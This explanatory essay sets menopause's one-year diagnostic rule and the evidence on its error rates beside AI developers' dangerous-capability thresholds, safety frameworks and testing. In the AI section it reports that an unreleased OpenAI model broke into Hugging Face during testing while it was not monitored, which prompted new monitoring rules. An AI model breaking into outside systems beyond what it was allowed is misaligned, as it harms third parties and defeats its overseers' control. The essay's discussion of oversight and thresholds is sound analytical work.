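# Defining a Hidden Threshold by a Delayed Sign: Menopause's One-Year Rule and Dangerous AI Capability Levels

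## What is the one-year rule, and what is a dangerous AI capability threshold?

Menopause is the permanent end of menstruation. Most women reach it between the ages of 45 and 55, and doctors recognize it only after twelve months without a period. If a 51-year-old woman's most recent period was eight months ago, nobody can yet say whether she has reached menopause. A period next week would show that she hasn't. If four more months pass without one, her doctor will conclude that she reached menopause at the time of that last period, a year earlier.

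A rule like this is used to identify a change that nobody can observe directly. Its users pick an observable sign, wait until it has been absent for a fixed time, and then declare that the change has happened. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have a similar problem. They have set levels of ability at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but they cannot see directly when a model reaches them. Whether a waiting rule could mark that point too depends on details of both cases, and the medical one is much better understood.

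### The biology and the definition

An ovary holds a stock of follicles, small sacs that each contain an immature egg. In a normal cycle, the pituitary gland releases follicle-stimulating hormone (FSH), which makes a few follicles grow. The growing follicles produce estrogen, which thickens the lining of the womb and reduces the release of FSH. If no pregnancy follows, the womb sheds its lining as a period.

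As the ovaries' non-renewable stock of follicles runs down, the ovaries respond less to FSH, the pituitary releases more of it, and some cycles pass without an egg. Periods come closer together or further apart, and the flow changes. Eventually too few follicles are left to keep the cycle going. *What is menopause?*, an information sheet from the Australasian Menopause Society, describes this end point as a loss of follicles that stops the cyclical production of estrogen and progesterone, and puts the average age of menopause at about 51.

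*Menopause education* (2026), a page of definitions from the European Menopause and Andropause Society (EMAS), gives the current wording of the rule. Natural menopause has occurred after 12 consecutive months of amenorrhea (absence of periods), provided that the cause is the loss of follicular activity and that there is no other obvious cause, such as a disease or an ordinary bodily state like pregnancy.

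A staging system called STRAW+10 gives a fuller account. In September 2011, 41 scientists met in Washington to revise a scheme that the Stages of Reproductive Aging Workshop had drawn up ten years before. Harlow, Gass and colleagues published the result in 2012 as *Executive summary of the Stages of Reproductive Aging Workshop + 10*. They number the stages outward from the final menstrual period, which is stage 0. The stages nearest to it are as follows.

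| Stage | Name | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| −3b | Late reproductive | Regular cycles and unchanged FSH, but few follicles and low anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH), which follicles make |
| −3a | Late reproductive | Slightly shorter cycles; FSH higher and more variable |
| −2 | Early menopausal transition | Consecutive cycles differ in length by 7 days or more, and do so again within ten cycles |
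| −1 | Late menopausal transition | A gap of 60 days or more between periods; lasts one to three years on average |
| 0 | Final menstrual period | The last bleed |
| +1a | Early postmenopause | The twelve months without bleeding |
| +1b | Early postmenopause | One more year, in which hormone levels finish changing |
| +1c | Early postmenopause | Stable high FSH and low estrogen, for three to six years |
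| +2 | Late postmenopause | Little further hormonal change |

Two of the earlier stages also require a short wait to confirm. A cycle of unusual length counts as the start of the early transition only if another follows within ten cycles, and the late transition begins with a gap between periods that has to last at least 60 days. The final menstrual period requires the longest wait because it looks like any other period when it happens. Hormone levels do not identify it either. During the late transition, FSH swings between menopausal levels and levels typical of younger women, and on average it keeps rising for about two years after the final period before it settles.

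Harlow and colleagues wanted a system that would let doctors classify women prospectively, using cheap and noninvasive tests. They kept the final menstrual period at the center of the scheme even though it does not allow prospective classification. They relied on bleeding because hormone assays cost money and had no common international standard, while any woman can keep a record of her periods.

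EMAS defines perimenopause, the unsettled years around the last period, as ending twelve months after that period, but it defines postmenopause as starting at that period, so the year in between belongs to both. The woman of 51 is perimenopausal today and may also be postmenopausal. I would not call this odd overlap an error, because both labels are useful. We can call her perimenopausal from what anyone can know now, and use "postmenopausal" for what later turns out to have been true.

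### The five parts of the rule

The rule comes apart into five pieces, and anyone building an AI version would have to find a counterpart for each.

The *hidden state* is the condition that the rule is meant to detect and that nobody can observe directly, here the end of ovarian function. The one-year wait exists only because this state is hidden. When a surgeon has removed both ovaries, AMS calls the diagnosis obvious, and nobody waits a year to make it.

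Bleeding is the *signal*, the observable event whose presence or absence we use to infer the hidden state. It is easy to observe and has a direct causal link to working follicles. A normal period is good evidence that the ovaries still work, but a missing period is much weaker evidence that they have stopped, because it could mean many other things. The rest of the rule deals with that ambiguity.

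The *window* is the fixed period over which the signal must stay absent, here twelve months. Gaps of 60 days or more between periods are typical of the late transition, so a window of two or three months would produce many false declarations that a woman has reached menopause. A twelve-month window prevents most of them, though not all.

The *exclusions* cover gaps in bleeding that have causes other than running out of follicles. After a hysterectomy, or an ablation that destroys the lining of the womb, doctors cannot use a woman's periods to determine her stage and have to rely on hormone tests. Polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder, spaces periods far apart for reasons other than ovarian aging. After chemotherapy, bleeding sometimes returns even after a year or more. Too many exclusions, however, can leave the rule of little use. The 2001 version of STRAW also left out smokers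 and women with a body mass index above 30, and the second group alone made up 38% of American women. Harlow and colleagues readmitted both groups because later studies had shown that smoking and weight affect the timing of the transition but not its course.

Finally, the doctor who declares menopause dates it to the start of the window. This *dating back* makes the medical record accurate, but it doesn't help the woman during that year, when she has to act without knowing whether she has reached menopause. AMS notes that pregnancy can still occur in perimenopause and that women need contraception, so the cautious default is for the woman of 51 to act as if she were still fertile. If it turns out that she wasn't, she has lost fairly little.

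### Capability thresholds

Developers train large AI models on data rather than programming each ability, so they learn what a new model can do largely by testing it. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in a *safety framework*, a policy that also sets out the safeguards for each threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework.

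Ideally, a company chooses a measurable proxy for risk and sets a level on it. If a model reaches that level, protections of a stated strength must be in place, and if the company cannot provide them, it should pause. Stelling and colleagues take this ideal from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. When they graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, the best scored 34% and the median was 18%. They found thresholds defined by words like "severe" with no measurable condition, and promises that a company "may consider" a pause. The grades cover only what companies have put in writing, and actual practice could be better or worse.

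These frameworks now have some legal weight. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet both sets of requirements, and said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

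The threshold for biological weapons is one example of what such a policy contains. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the area. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

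To observe this state directly, someone would have to give the model to one group of novices, give a second group only the tools of 2021, and see which group produced more working weapons. Nobody is going to run that experiment to the end, so developers have to infer the state. The state of an ovary is also hidden, but for a different reason.

OpenAI does so in two steps. Automated tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI decided beforehand would suggest that the model may have crossed the line. If the results are unclear, the company can commission slower work, including studies in real laboratories and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then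 weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

Test results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with its best supporting software, on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It still treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

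The one-year rule gives doctors an exact sign, twelve months without bleeding, for a biological change without clear boundaries. The AI companies describe the dangerous state at some length but don't specify exactly what sign would show that a model has reached it. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. A woman can apply the medical rule herself with a calendar, whereas judging whether a model has passed the biological capability threshold takes a committee.

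### What a crossing sets off

When a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology, the company must have strong security controls to prevent theft of the model, and must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's protections at the corresponding threshold include classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous exchanges), exemptions for vetted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, which a model would reach in biology if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. Such a model requires safeguards even during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

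In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level in any category. In summer 2026 it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company had paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model meets the threshold, making it the company's first at the Critical level.

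So the declaration came last, and OpenAI treated doubt as enough reason to act, much as the woman of 51 keeps using contraception. An unreleased OpenAI model also prompted the rewrite by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running the new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. A cautious default helps only if someone already suspects that the hidden state might be present.

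### Lagging proxies and leading indicators

A *lagging proxy* is an observable sign that appears only after the change it stands for has happened. A year without bleeding is a lagging proxy for menopause, since it dates the last period but gives no warning of it. A *leading indicator* moves before the change it is meant to warn of. AMH is one for menopause, because it is already low in stage −3b, while periods are still regular and FSH has not moved. But a woman cannot tell from a low reading when her last period will come, and in 2012 Harlow and colleagues could not set a numerical cutoff because there was no standard assay.

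Whether a sign leads or lags depends on which change it is compared with. A 60-day gap between periods marks the start of the late menopausal transition but lags it, and leads the final menstrual period by one to three years on average.

For the biological threshold, the obvious lagging proxy would be an attack that investigators traced to a model's help, but no developer would choose to wait for that. Test scores can serve as leading indicators, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work well before a novice could turn those answers into a weapon. In its June 2025 post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said that access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. It also said that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level, and described the safeguards it was preparing. Such early preparation is policy under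 the Preparedness Framework, where work on safeguards starts when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Unusually, the framework's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement also includes a lagging indicator, a speed-up in AI progress that has to last for several months.

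## How often is a year without bleeding a false sign of menopause?

Roughly one in ten women aged 45 and over who have gone twelve months without bleeding will have another period. This figure comes from *Probability of menopause with increasing duration of amenorrhea in middle-aged women* (Wallace, Sherman and colleagues, 1979), which used diaries in which women recorded their bleeding as it happened instead of recalling it years later. Co-author Alan Treloar had founded the long-running diary study now called TREMIN, which other researchers later used, along with three more cohorts, to check the STRAW stages.

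The researchers used women's diaries to find the first time each woman went a given number of days without bleeding, then read on to see whether she bled again. After 180 days without bleeding, between 45% and 72% of the women had reached menopause, depending on their age. After 360 days, 90% had.

A six-month window would produce a false declaration of menopause for between 28 and 55 women in every 100, and a twelve-month window for about 10. That is a good argument for waiting a year instead of six months, but a weaker one for choosing a year over, say, fifteen months, because these figures give no particular reason to stop at 360 days. *A review of menopause nomenclature* (Ambikairajah, Walsh and Cherbuin, 2022) starts its history of the current definition with a World Health Organization group that chose twelve months. The group could have chosen a longer period if it had wanted fewer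 errors.

Doctors may take a bleed after a long gap for a late period, but once they have declared menopause, they have to look for disease. Wallace and colleagues offered their figures partly to help doctors judge whether a bleed was a late period or a sign of disease. The error rate is a little uncertain, because some women who bleed after a year have reached menopause and are bleeding for another reason. Bleeding is most likely to return soon after the twelve months end, and it becomes uncommon after about three years.

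### Why the same gap means less at 45 than at 53

Wallace and colleagues found that the probability of menopause after a gap of any given length rose with age. At 45 most women have several years of periods ahead of them. If one of them goes six months without bleeding, she may have reached menopause early, but she may well be having one of the long pauses of the menopausal transition. At 53 most women have already had their last period and the rest are probably close to it, so a six-month gap usually turns out to be permanent.

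The gap is the same evidence for a woman of 45 as for a woman of 53, but they start from different odds. In the diary figures, the odds that a 180-day gap was permanent ranged from about 0.8:1 to about 2.6:1. A single figure of 90% at 360 days therefore probably overstates the rule's accuracy at 45 and understates it at 53.

Other conditions that stop periods are also more common in younger women. In *Testosterone and pre-androgens by age and menopausal stage at midlife*, researchers accepted a year without bleeding as menopause in women under 58 only if they reported no eating disorder and did not have a very low body weight. In *Association of Parity and Breastfeeding With Risk of Early Natural Menopause*, a study of American nurses, some women reported on one questionnaire that they were past menopause and on a later one that they were not. For these women, the researchers required twelve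 months without a period and then the same answer on at least three questionnaires in a row. The questionnaires went out every two years, so confirmation took at least four years. Researchers can wait that long because they only need an accurate date, but a patient has to make decisions in the meantime.

Advice on when to stop contraception depends on a woman's age. *Contraception for Women Aged Over 40 Years* (2017), from the Faculty of Sexual and Reproductive Healthcare (FSRH), the British professional body in this field, covers women who use non-hormonal methods. It advises those aged 40 to 50 to continue until they have gone two years without a period, and those over 50 until they have gone one. EMAS's *Menopausal health* (2026) gives the same advice. Sexual Health Victoria (2025), an Australian service, specifies that the single year has to fall after the woman's fiftieth birthday, so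 someone whose last period came six months before she turned 50 would wait eighteen months in all.

The longer wait for younger women makes sense because a false declaration of menopause is both more likely at their age and more consequential. A woman of 44 whose ovaries are still working is more likely to conceive than a woman of 52 in the same position. There is less evidence for the exact lengths of the wait. FSRH concedes that there is "very little scientific evidence" on when to stop contraception, and says it gives the advice because women ask for it.

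FSRH says that women can generally stop contraception at 55 even if they still have periods, because natural conception is exceptionally rare by then. EMAS notes well-documented cases of it in women in their late fifties. The decision to stop contraception depends on whether a woman can still become pregnant, and at 55 her age is a better guide to that than whether her periods have stopped.

### After treatment for breast cancer

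After chemotherapy, a year without bleeding is a much less reliable sign of menopause, because the treatment can stop periods temporarily or permanently in much younger women.

Poorvu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment-related amenorrhea in a modern, prospective cohort study of young women*, followed American and Canadian women diagnosed with breast cancer at 40 or younger. Three-quarters of them received chemotherapy. In regular surveys, the women reported the date of their last period. At the one-year survey, the researchers counted a woman as amenorrheic if her last period was more than six months earlier. They did not require a full year because some women keep bleeding for the first few months of treatment. At the two-year survey, they required more than eighteen months.

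The first test classed 286 of 789 women as amenorrheic, and 183 of them (64%) reported a period on a later survey, within five years of diagnosis. The second classed 120 of 699 as amenorrheic, and 13 of them (11%) bled again. The 64% comes from a six-month gap, so it is not the failure rate of the twelve-month rule. Only 79 of the 789 women had gone twelve months without a period by the first of these surveys.

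Sukumvanich, Case and colleagues (2010) tested the twelve-month rule itself in an older study, *Incidence and time course of bleeding after long-term amenorrhea after breast cancer*. They had 466 breast cancer patients aged 20 to 45 fill in monthly bleeding calendars, which are better evidence than a remembered date, and checked who bled again in the three years after a gap in bleeding.

| Study | Women | Time without bleeding | Share who bled again |
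|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | 45 and over, natural menopause | 180 days | 28–55%, depending on age |
| | | 360 days | 10% |
| Sukumvanich and colleagues | 20 to 45, after chemotherapy | 6 months | About half |
| | | 1 year | 29% |
| | | 2 years | 10% |
| Poorvu and colleagues | 40 or younger at diagnosis of breast cancer | Over 6 months | 64% |
| | | Over 18 months | 11% |

After chemotherapy, the one-year rule is wrong about three times as often as it is in the diaries of older women, and it takes two years without bleeding to reach the same error rate. None of the 10% who bled again after two years had regular periods. Among women who had gone six months without bleeding, 68% of those on one common chemotherapy combination bled again, compared with 23% on another. Among those who had gone a full year, Sukumvanich and colleagues found no significant difference between the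 treatments.

#### Could other drugs explain the returning periods?

Some young patients take GnRH agonists to shut down their ovaries. These drugs cut off the hormonal signal from the pituitary, so periods stop during treatment and can come back afterwards. If the cohort of younger women had included many patients on these drugs, the 183 might have started bleeding again mostly because they stopped taking them.

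Poorvu and colleagues left a woman out of any survey at which she reported taking a GnRH agonist within the year, but let her back in at later ones, so the drugs probably explain few of the 183 cases. The drugs may also have hidden other cases, because a woman who was amenorrheic at one year and then started a GnRH agonist would have had no period to report, even if her ovaries could have recovered. The cohort also shrank, from 789 women with usable answers at one year to 430 at five, and anyone who left before her periods returned would not appear among the 183. The true share is more likely to be above 64% than below it.

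Tamoxifen is harder to discount. This drug blocks the action of estrogen on breast tumors and can stop periods by itself, and 58% of the women were taking it at one year. Among women who had no chemotherapy, 23 of the 115 on tamoxifen were amenorrheic at one year, compared with 5 of the 80 not taking it. The study did not exclude tamoxifen users, so some of the 286 may have stopped having periods more because of the drug than because of any damage to the ovaries. These cases are still a problem for the rule, because a doctor sees the same gap in bleeding and has the same difficulty interpreting it.

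Blood tests support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Impact of chemotherapy-induced amenorrhea in breast cancer patients* (Meng, Tian and colleagues, 2013) compared bleeding with hormone levels in 73 Chinese patients, none of them on GnRH agonists. Hormones reached the postmenopausal range about 21 months after bleeding stopped in women aged 46 to 49, and about 17 months after in women aged 50 and over. The researchers concluded that twelve months was not a reasonable criterion after chemotherapy. But FSH also keeps rising for about two years after a natural final period, so this delay does not show that the ovaries are still working. The returning periods are much stronger evidence. Bleeding and hormone levels also agreed poorly in the *NRG Oncology/NSABP B-47 menstrual history study*, a larger American trial.

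A false declaration of menopause can harm these patients. Aromatase inhibitors, which doctors use against hormone-sensitive breast cancer after menopause, don't work properly on their own if the ovaries start working again. Poorvu and colleagues therefore favor giving women aged 40 or younger drugs to suppress the ovaries after chemotherapy, without waiting to see whether periods return. They accept that this will mean treating a few women whose ovaries have already stopped for good.

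### When there is no bleeding to watch

For many women in midlife, periods are absent or misleading for reasons that have nothing to do with the ovaries.

A hysterectomy removes the womb, but surgeons often leave the ovaries in place. *Accurate categorisation of menopausal status for research studies* points out that ovulation and the monthly rise and fall of hormones can then continue without any bleeding. Applied mechanically, the one-year rule would classify all of these women as menopausal a year after the operation. Endometrial ablation causes a similar problem because the ovaries keep working.

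Hormonal medicines can cause the one-year rule to give a false sign of menopause or to miss it. Most women on hormonal contraception have altered bleeding or none, so a woman with an implant or a hormonal IUD may go years without a period while her ovaries still work. The rule could then wrongly classify her as menopausal. Women who take hormone therapy for menopausal symptoms in monthly sequences usually have regular bleeds, which can continue after menopause, so the rule might never detect it.

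FSRH addresses this with a blood test. A woman over 50 who has no periods while using a progestogen-only method, such as an implant, can have her FSH measured. If the reading is above 30 units per liter, she can stop the contraceptive after one more year, counted from the test rather than from her last period. If it is lower, she continues and repeats the test a year later. If she would rather not have the test, she can keep using the contraceptive until 55. Combined pills, which also contain estrogen, suppress FSH too strongly for the test to be useful, and FSRH advises women to change to another method at 50.

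Researchers more often leave such women out. *Estimating age of menopause in mothers in the ALSPAC Study*, which used a long-running British study of families, discarded responses from women who were using hormonal contraception or hormone therapy at the time, or whose periods had stopped for reasons such as chemotherapy, ablation or pregnancy. Of the 7,197 women who had answered at least one relevant questionnaire or attended a clinic, 5,949 remained. *Unraveling the associations of age and menopause with cardiovascular risk factors*, which also used a large sample, excluded the 6.2% of women who had had a hysterectomy and the 3.0% with an IUD, among others. It still could not determine the menopausal status of 7.2% of the remaining women.

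### The Monash criticism

In 2025 a group at Monash University in Melbourne argued that doctors should stop leaving these women unclassified. Their study covered 5,509 women aged 40 to 69. Moderate to severe hot flushes and night sweats were about five times as common in perimenopause as before it, according to the university's *First of its kind study explores symptom prevalence across the menopause transition*. Other symptoms distinguished the stages less well. Poor memory, for example, was only 1.7 times as likely in early perimenopause as before it, because many premenopausal women have it too.

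The group proposed that hot flushes and night sweats should be a diagnostic criterion when bleeding cannot show a woman's stage, as after a hysterectomy or an ablation, or with a hormonal IUD. They also wanted to reclassify women who still have regular cycles but have hot flushes and much heavier or lighter periods than before. These women count as premenopausal under the present criteria, yet their symptoms are about as severe as those of women in early perimenopause. The label has practical consequences, since almost 40% of the perimenopausal women in the study had troublesome, untreated flushes or sweats.

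This is a fair complaint about perimenopause, but a much weaker case for replacing the twelve-month rule, because hot flushes do not mark the end of the process. In *Redrawing the map*, an account of the study, its senior author, Davis, notes that they may persist for years after menopause. A woman without a womb can therefore learn from hot flushes that her hormones are changing, but not whether her ovaries have stopped. The absence of hot flushes is even less informative, because some women never have them and combined pills suppress them.

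The evidence is also limited because the Monash researchers surveyed women only once and sorted them into stages largely by their bleeding. They therefore measured how well symptoms match the existing stages in women whose stage was already clear. Finding out how well symptoms indicate the stage of women who have no periods to check the symptoms against would take a study that followed such women over time.

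The existing criteria have the advantage of being widely shared, at least for postmenopause. Of the 128 studies that Ambikairajah and colleagues examined, 80 required at least twelve months without bleeding and 26 did not define postmenopause. The missing definitions already make results hard to compare, and a second standard would make it harder. The modified staging system that the Monash group uses alongside STRAW+10 considers hot flushes in deciding when perimenopause begins, but so far it still requires a year without a period for postmenopause.

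## What do hormone tests add to the one-year rule?

For a healthy woman over 45, hormone tests usually add nothing, because doctors normally diagnose menopause at that age from what she tells them about her periods. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, advises doctors to identify menopause without laboratory tests in otherwise healthy women of 45 or over who have symptoms, meet the one-year rule and do not use hormonal contraception. It also says doctors should not use certain tests for this purpose at that age, including AMH, estradiol (the main form of estrogen) and ultrasound counts of follicles. FSH is not one of these tests, and it is still useful when some kinds of contraception have stopped a woman's bleeding.

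For women who have had a hysterectomy, NICE has doctors rely on symptoms such as hot flushes. Harlow and colleagues preferred to measure these women's hormone levels, but warned that a single sample can be misleading and that surgery itself may raise FSH for a while.

### Why a single reading settles so little

FSH swings widely during the menopausal transition because ovarian activity can change from one month to the next, and a blood sample reflects that activity only around the day of the test. Estradiol generally moves in the opposite direction from FSH and is sometimes very high, according to *Diagnostic role of follicle-stimulating hormone (FSH) measurements during the menopausal transition* (1994), a review of the early evidence.

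Suppose a 49-year-old woman has a blood test in a month when no follicle is growing. Her FSH is high, so she concludes that she can no longer conceive, but two months later a follicle responds and she ovulates. The review found hormone patterns consistent with normal ovulation in women who had already had a postmenopausal reading, and concluded that measuring FSH was of little or no value during the transition.

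### Why doctors test younger women

Before age 40, a gap in periods often has a cause other than menopause, such as pregnancy, polycystic ovary syndrome or a thyroid disorder. Doctors also have to consider premature ovarian insufficiency (POI), the loss of ovarian activity before 40. Older studies estimated that POI affects about 1% of women, while recent ones put the figure at up to 3.5%. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology's *POI Guideline 2024* requires at least four months of absent or irregular periods and an FSH level above 25 international units per liter (IU/L) for a diagnosis.

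FSH is more useful when a younger woman's periods stop, because the doctor needs to find the cause. A high level means that the pituitary is signaling the ovaries and they are not responding, which rules out many of the other explanations. In a woman of 51, the cause is rarely in doubt. She wants to know whether her periods will come back, and FSH predicts that poorly.

FSH normally stays below the cutoff of 25 in premenopausal women, even at its peak just before ovulation, so doctors can take the sample on any day of the cycle. The cutoff is also low enough to include women whose immune systems have attacked their ovaries. In one study that ESHRE cites, their levels ranged from 26 to 64, compared with 61 to 166 in women whose POI had no known cause. ESHRE says there is too little good evidence for a definitive cutoff, and published ones range from 15 to 50. In older women, however, Harlow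 and colleagues give a level above 25 as typical of the late menopausal transition, when the last period may still be a year or more away.

NICE and ESHRE disagree about how many tests a younger woman needs. NICE requires two high FSH readings, four to six weeks apart, to diagnose POI. Panay, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based guideline*, the published summary of ESHRE's recommendations, list the move to a single test among the main changes since 2015. In POI the ovaries work on and off, so a normal second reading can be accurate even though the woman has the condition. ESHRE warns that a second test may "paradoxically confuse the situation" and keeps it for unclear cases. Two readings would clearly be better if the ovaries stayed in one state and the laboratory sometimes measured it wrongly. For POI, the argument for a single test seems better, although ESHRE's criteria rest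 more on clinical expertise than on trials.

A doctor who diagnoses POI also claims less than one who declares menopause. ESHRE prefers "insufficiency" to "failure" because the condition fluctuates, and Harlow and colleagues note that a substantial proportion of these women start having periods again after a confirmed diagnosis. The diagnosis was still correct in those cases, because it never implied that the ovaries had stopped for good. So the blood test is only part of the reason that four months can be enough for a woman of 35 when a woman of 51 has to wait twelve. Delay is also more harmful to the younger woman, because she faces many years of low estrogen, which can damage her bones and heart. ESHRE recommends hormone therapy until the usual age of menopause.

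Pulse's *NICE menopause guidelines*, a summary for British family doctors, recommends considering an FSH test for women aged 40 to 45 who have symptoms and a change in their cycle.

### How much certainty did the tests buy in the B-47 trial?

The *NRG Oncology/NSABP B-47 menstrual history study* lets us estimate how much a blood test adds to a gap in bleeding as a sign of menopause. It was part of a breast cancer trial of chemotherapy with and without the drug trastuzumab. The 1,458 women who joined the study had not yet reached menopause, and those analyzed were 44 on average. Study staff asked about their periods for three years, and most of the women also gave blood samples during the first two.

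The researchers counted a woman as amenorrheic if her last period was at least six months earlier, half the usual window. They classified hormone levels as postmenopausal if FSH was at least 50 IU/L and estradiol was below 20 picograms per milliliter. They then checked how many of the women who were amenorrheic at 12 months were still amenorrheic later.

| Amenorrheic at 12 months | Still amenorrheic at 24 months | Still amenorrheic at 36 months |
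|---|---|---|
| All women | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Women who also had high FSH and low estradiol | 84.1% | 74.8% |

The blood tests added about five percentage points of certainty. Even among women with both signs, a quarter were no longer amenorrheic at 36 months. The share who bled again at some point was probably higher, because a woman who had one period at month 15 and none afterwards would still count as amenorrheic at month 24.

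The *likelihood ratio*, the number by which a test result multiplies the odds, also measures the gain. Before the blood test, the odds that a woman would still have no periods at 24 months were about 3.8 to 1. With postmenopausal hormone levels they were about 5.3 to 1, so the likelihood ratio was only 1.4. Waiting a second year seems to raise the odds more. In the older study by Sukumvanich and colleagues, 29% of patients bled again after one year without a period and 10% after two, so the second year multiplied the odds of no further bleeding by nearly four. The patients and definitions differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

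The gain is slightly larger than the table shows, because the first row includes the women in the second. Based on the trial's other figures, about a third of the amenorrheic women probably had both hormone signs. If so, roughly 77% of the women without both signs were still amenorrheic at 24 months, seven or eight points below the rate for women with both.

#### Was later bleeding a fair way to judge the tests?

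A more serious problem is that these figures measure the blood tests' accuracy by whether periods came back, and periods were an unreliable sign in this group. Of the 648 women with complete data at 24 months, 410 had no periods but did not have postmenopausal hormone levels. Of those 410, 360 had taken tamoxifen, which can stop periods while the ovaries still work. A woman in that position counts in the table as a success for the bleeding rule, so the tests may be better at detecting working ovaries than the five points suggest.

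The hormone tests may also have missed some ovaries that had stopped working. Tamoxifen users had the lowest FSH levels in the trial, and Harlow and colleagues note that the drug can alter both FSH and estradiol. Bleeding and hormone results agreed barely more often than they would by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two hormones combined scored 0.09 against bleeding at 12 months and 0.08 at 24 months.

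The researchers still recommended testing FSH and estradiol before a woman starts an aromatase inhibitor, because even three years without a period did not guarantee that she was postmenopausal. That recommendation is consistent with the small gain in the table. Postmenopausal levels are weak evidence that the ovaries have stopped for good, but a clearly premenopausal estradiol level is strong evidence that they are working now, and a doctor needs to know that before prescribing the drug.

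### AMH as a leading indicator

FSH and estradiol reflect what the ovaries are doing now, whereas AMH is more closely related to how long they can continue. Each ovary has a reserve of resting follicles, which peaks at about 300,000 before birth. About 12% remain at age 30 and about 3% at 40, and only around 1,000 follicles are left at menopause. Small follicles that have started to grow produce AMH, while resting follicles do not. Because the growing follicles come from the reserve, AMH falls as the reserve runs down.

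Measuring antimullerian hormone (AMH) gives early warning of menopause but predicts its timing poorly. Wong and Anderson (2018), in *The role of antimullerian hormone in assessing ovarian damage*, report that an undetectable level predicted menopause within five years in only 60% of healthy women over 45. Many women of that age would reach menopause within five years whatever their AMH level. They also report that women with levels above 0.02 nanograms per milliliter had very little chance of menopause in the next five years, so a detectable level was more informative.

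Wong and Anderson concluded that nobody could yet accurately predict a healthy woman's age at menopause, mainly because anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH) falls along a different path in each woman. Women on combined contraceptive pills also have AMH levels about 19% lower than other women. In 2024 the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology still advised against routine AMH testing to predict premature ovarian insufficiency.

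A test that is accurate in patients can still perform badly as a screen. In the largest diagnostic study that ESHRE cites, with 410 women, an AMH level below 0.25 nanograms per milliliter correctly identified 92.5% of those with POI and wrongly flagged 10% of those without it. If doctors used this test on 1,000 women under 40, of whom 35 had POI, it would find about 32 of them and wrongly flag about 97 other women, so about three out of four low readings would be false alarms. POI is much more common among women whose periods have stopped, so a low reading is more likely to be correct for them, but ESHRE found no evidence that AMH was better than FSH even in that group.

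*A prospective longitudinal analysis of the predictors of amenorrhea* (Oktay, Turan and colleagues, 2023) followed 102 women having chemotherapy for breast cancer, aged 37 on average, who kept menstrual calendars. An undetectable AMH level straight after treatment predicted amenorrhea fairly well at six months but less well at 12 and 18 months, as the share of women with amenorrhea fell from 51% to 38% and then 31%. The level before treatment predicted amenorrhea about equally well at 12 and 18 months. The level after treatment is likely a worse long-term predictor because it can drop to almost nothing when chemotherapy destroys the growing follicles that make AMH, even if some of the reserve survives to replace them.

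### When is a second test worth adding?

A second test helps most if it measures something closer to the hidden state than the first test does and if it goes wrong for different reasons. This applies both to hormone tests and to second measures of AI progress.

Estradiol is a more direct sign of ovarian activity than bleeding is, because it comes mostly from the ovaries and does not depend on the womb. But even a perfect measurement of what a 48-year-old woman's ovaries are doing today would not show whether they will start working again months later.

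A second test adds less when it tends to make the same errors as the first. *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a textbook chapter on diagnosis, defines two tests as independent if the likelihood ratio for any pair of results is the product of their separate ratios. Its main example uses two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome in 5,556 fetuses, a thickened layer of fluid at the neck and a missing nasal bone. The first has a likelihood ratio of 7.0 and the second 27.8, so if they were independent, both signs together would multiply the odds of Down syndrome by about 194. The actual figure was 68.8. For a fetus with a 6% risk beforehand, both signs together raise the risk to 81%, whereas independent tests would have raised it to 92.5%. The chapter attributes the difference to slow development in some healthy fetuses, which can produce both signs.

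Chemotherapy can similarly affect the signs of menopause by shutting down the ovaries for a few months. Periods stop, estradiol falls and FSH rises. These signs accurately reflect the state of the ovaries at the time but wrongly suggest that the change is permanent. In the B-47 trial, 52.6% of the women had postmenopausal levels of both hormones at six months, but only 22% did at 24 months.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) examines how a hidden factor of this kind links the errors of two tests. When the factor is simply present or absent, the link depends on the product of its effects on each test. Suppose a share *p* of the women whose periods will return have the factor, and it raises the chance of a false sign by *d*₁ on one test and *d*₂ on the other. The two false signs then occur together more often than independent errors would, by

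*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂

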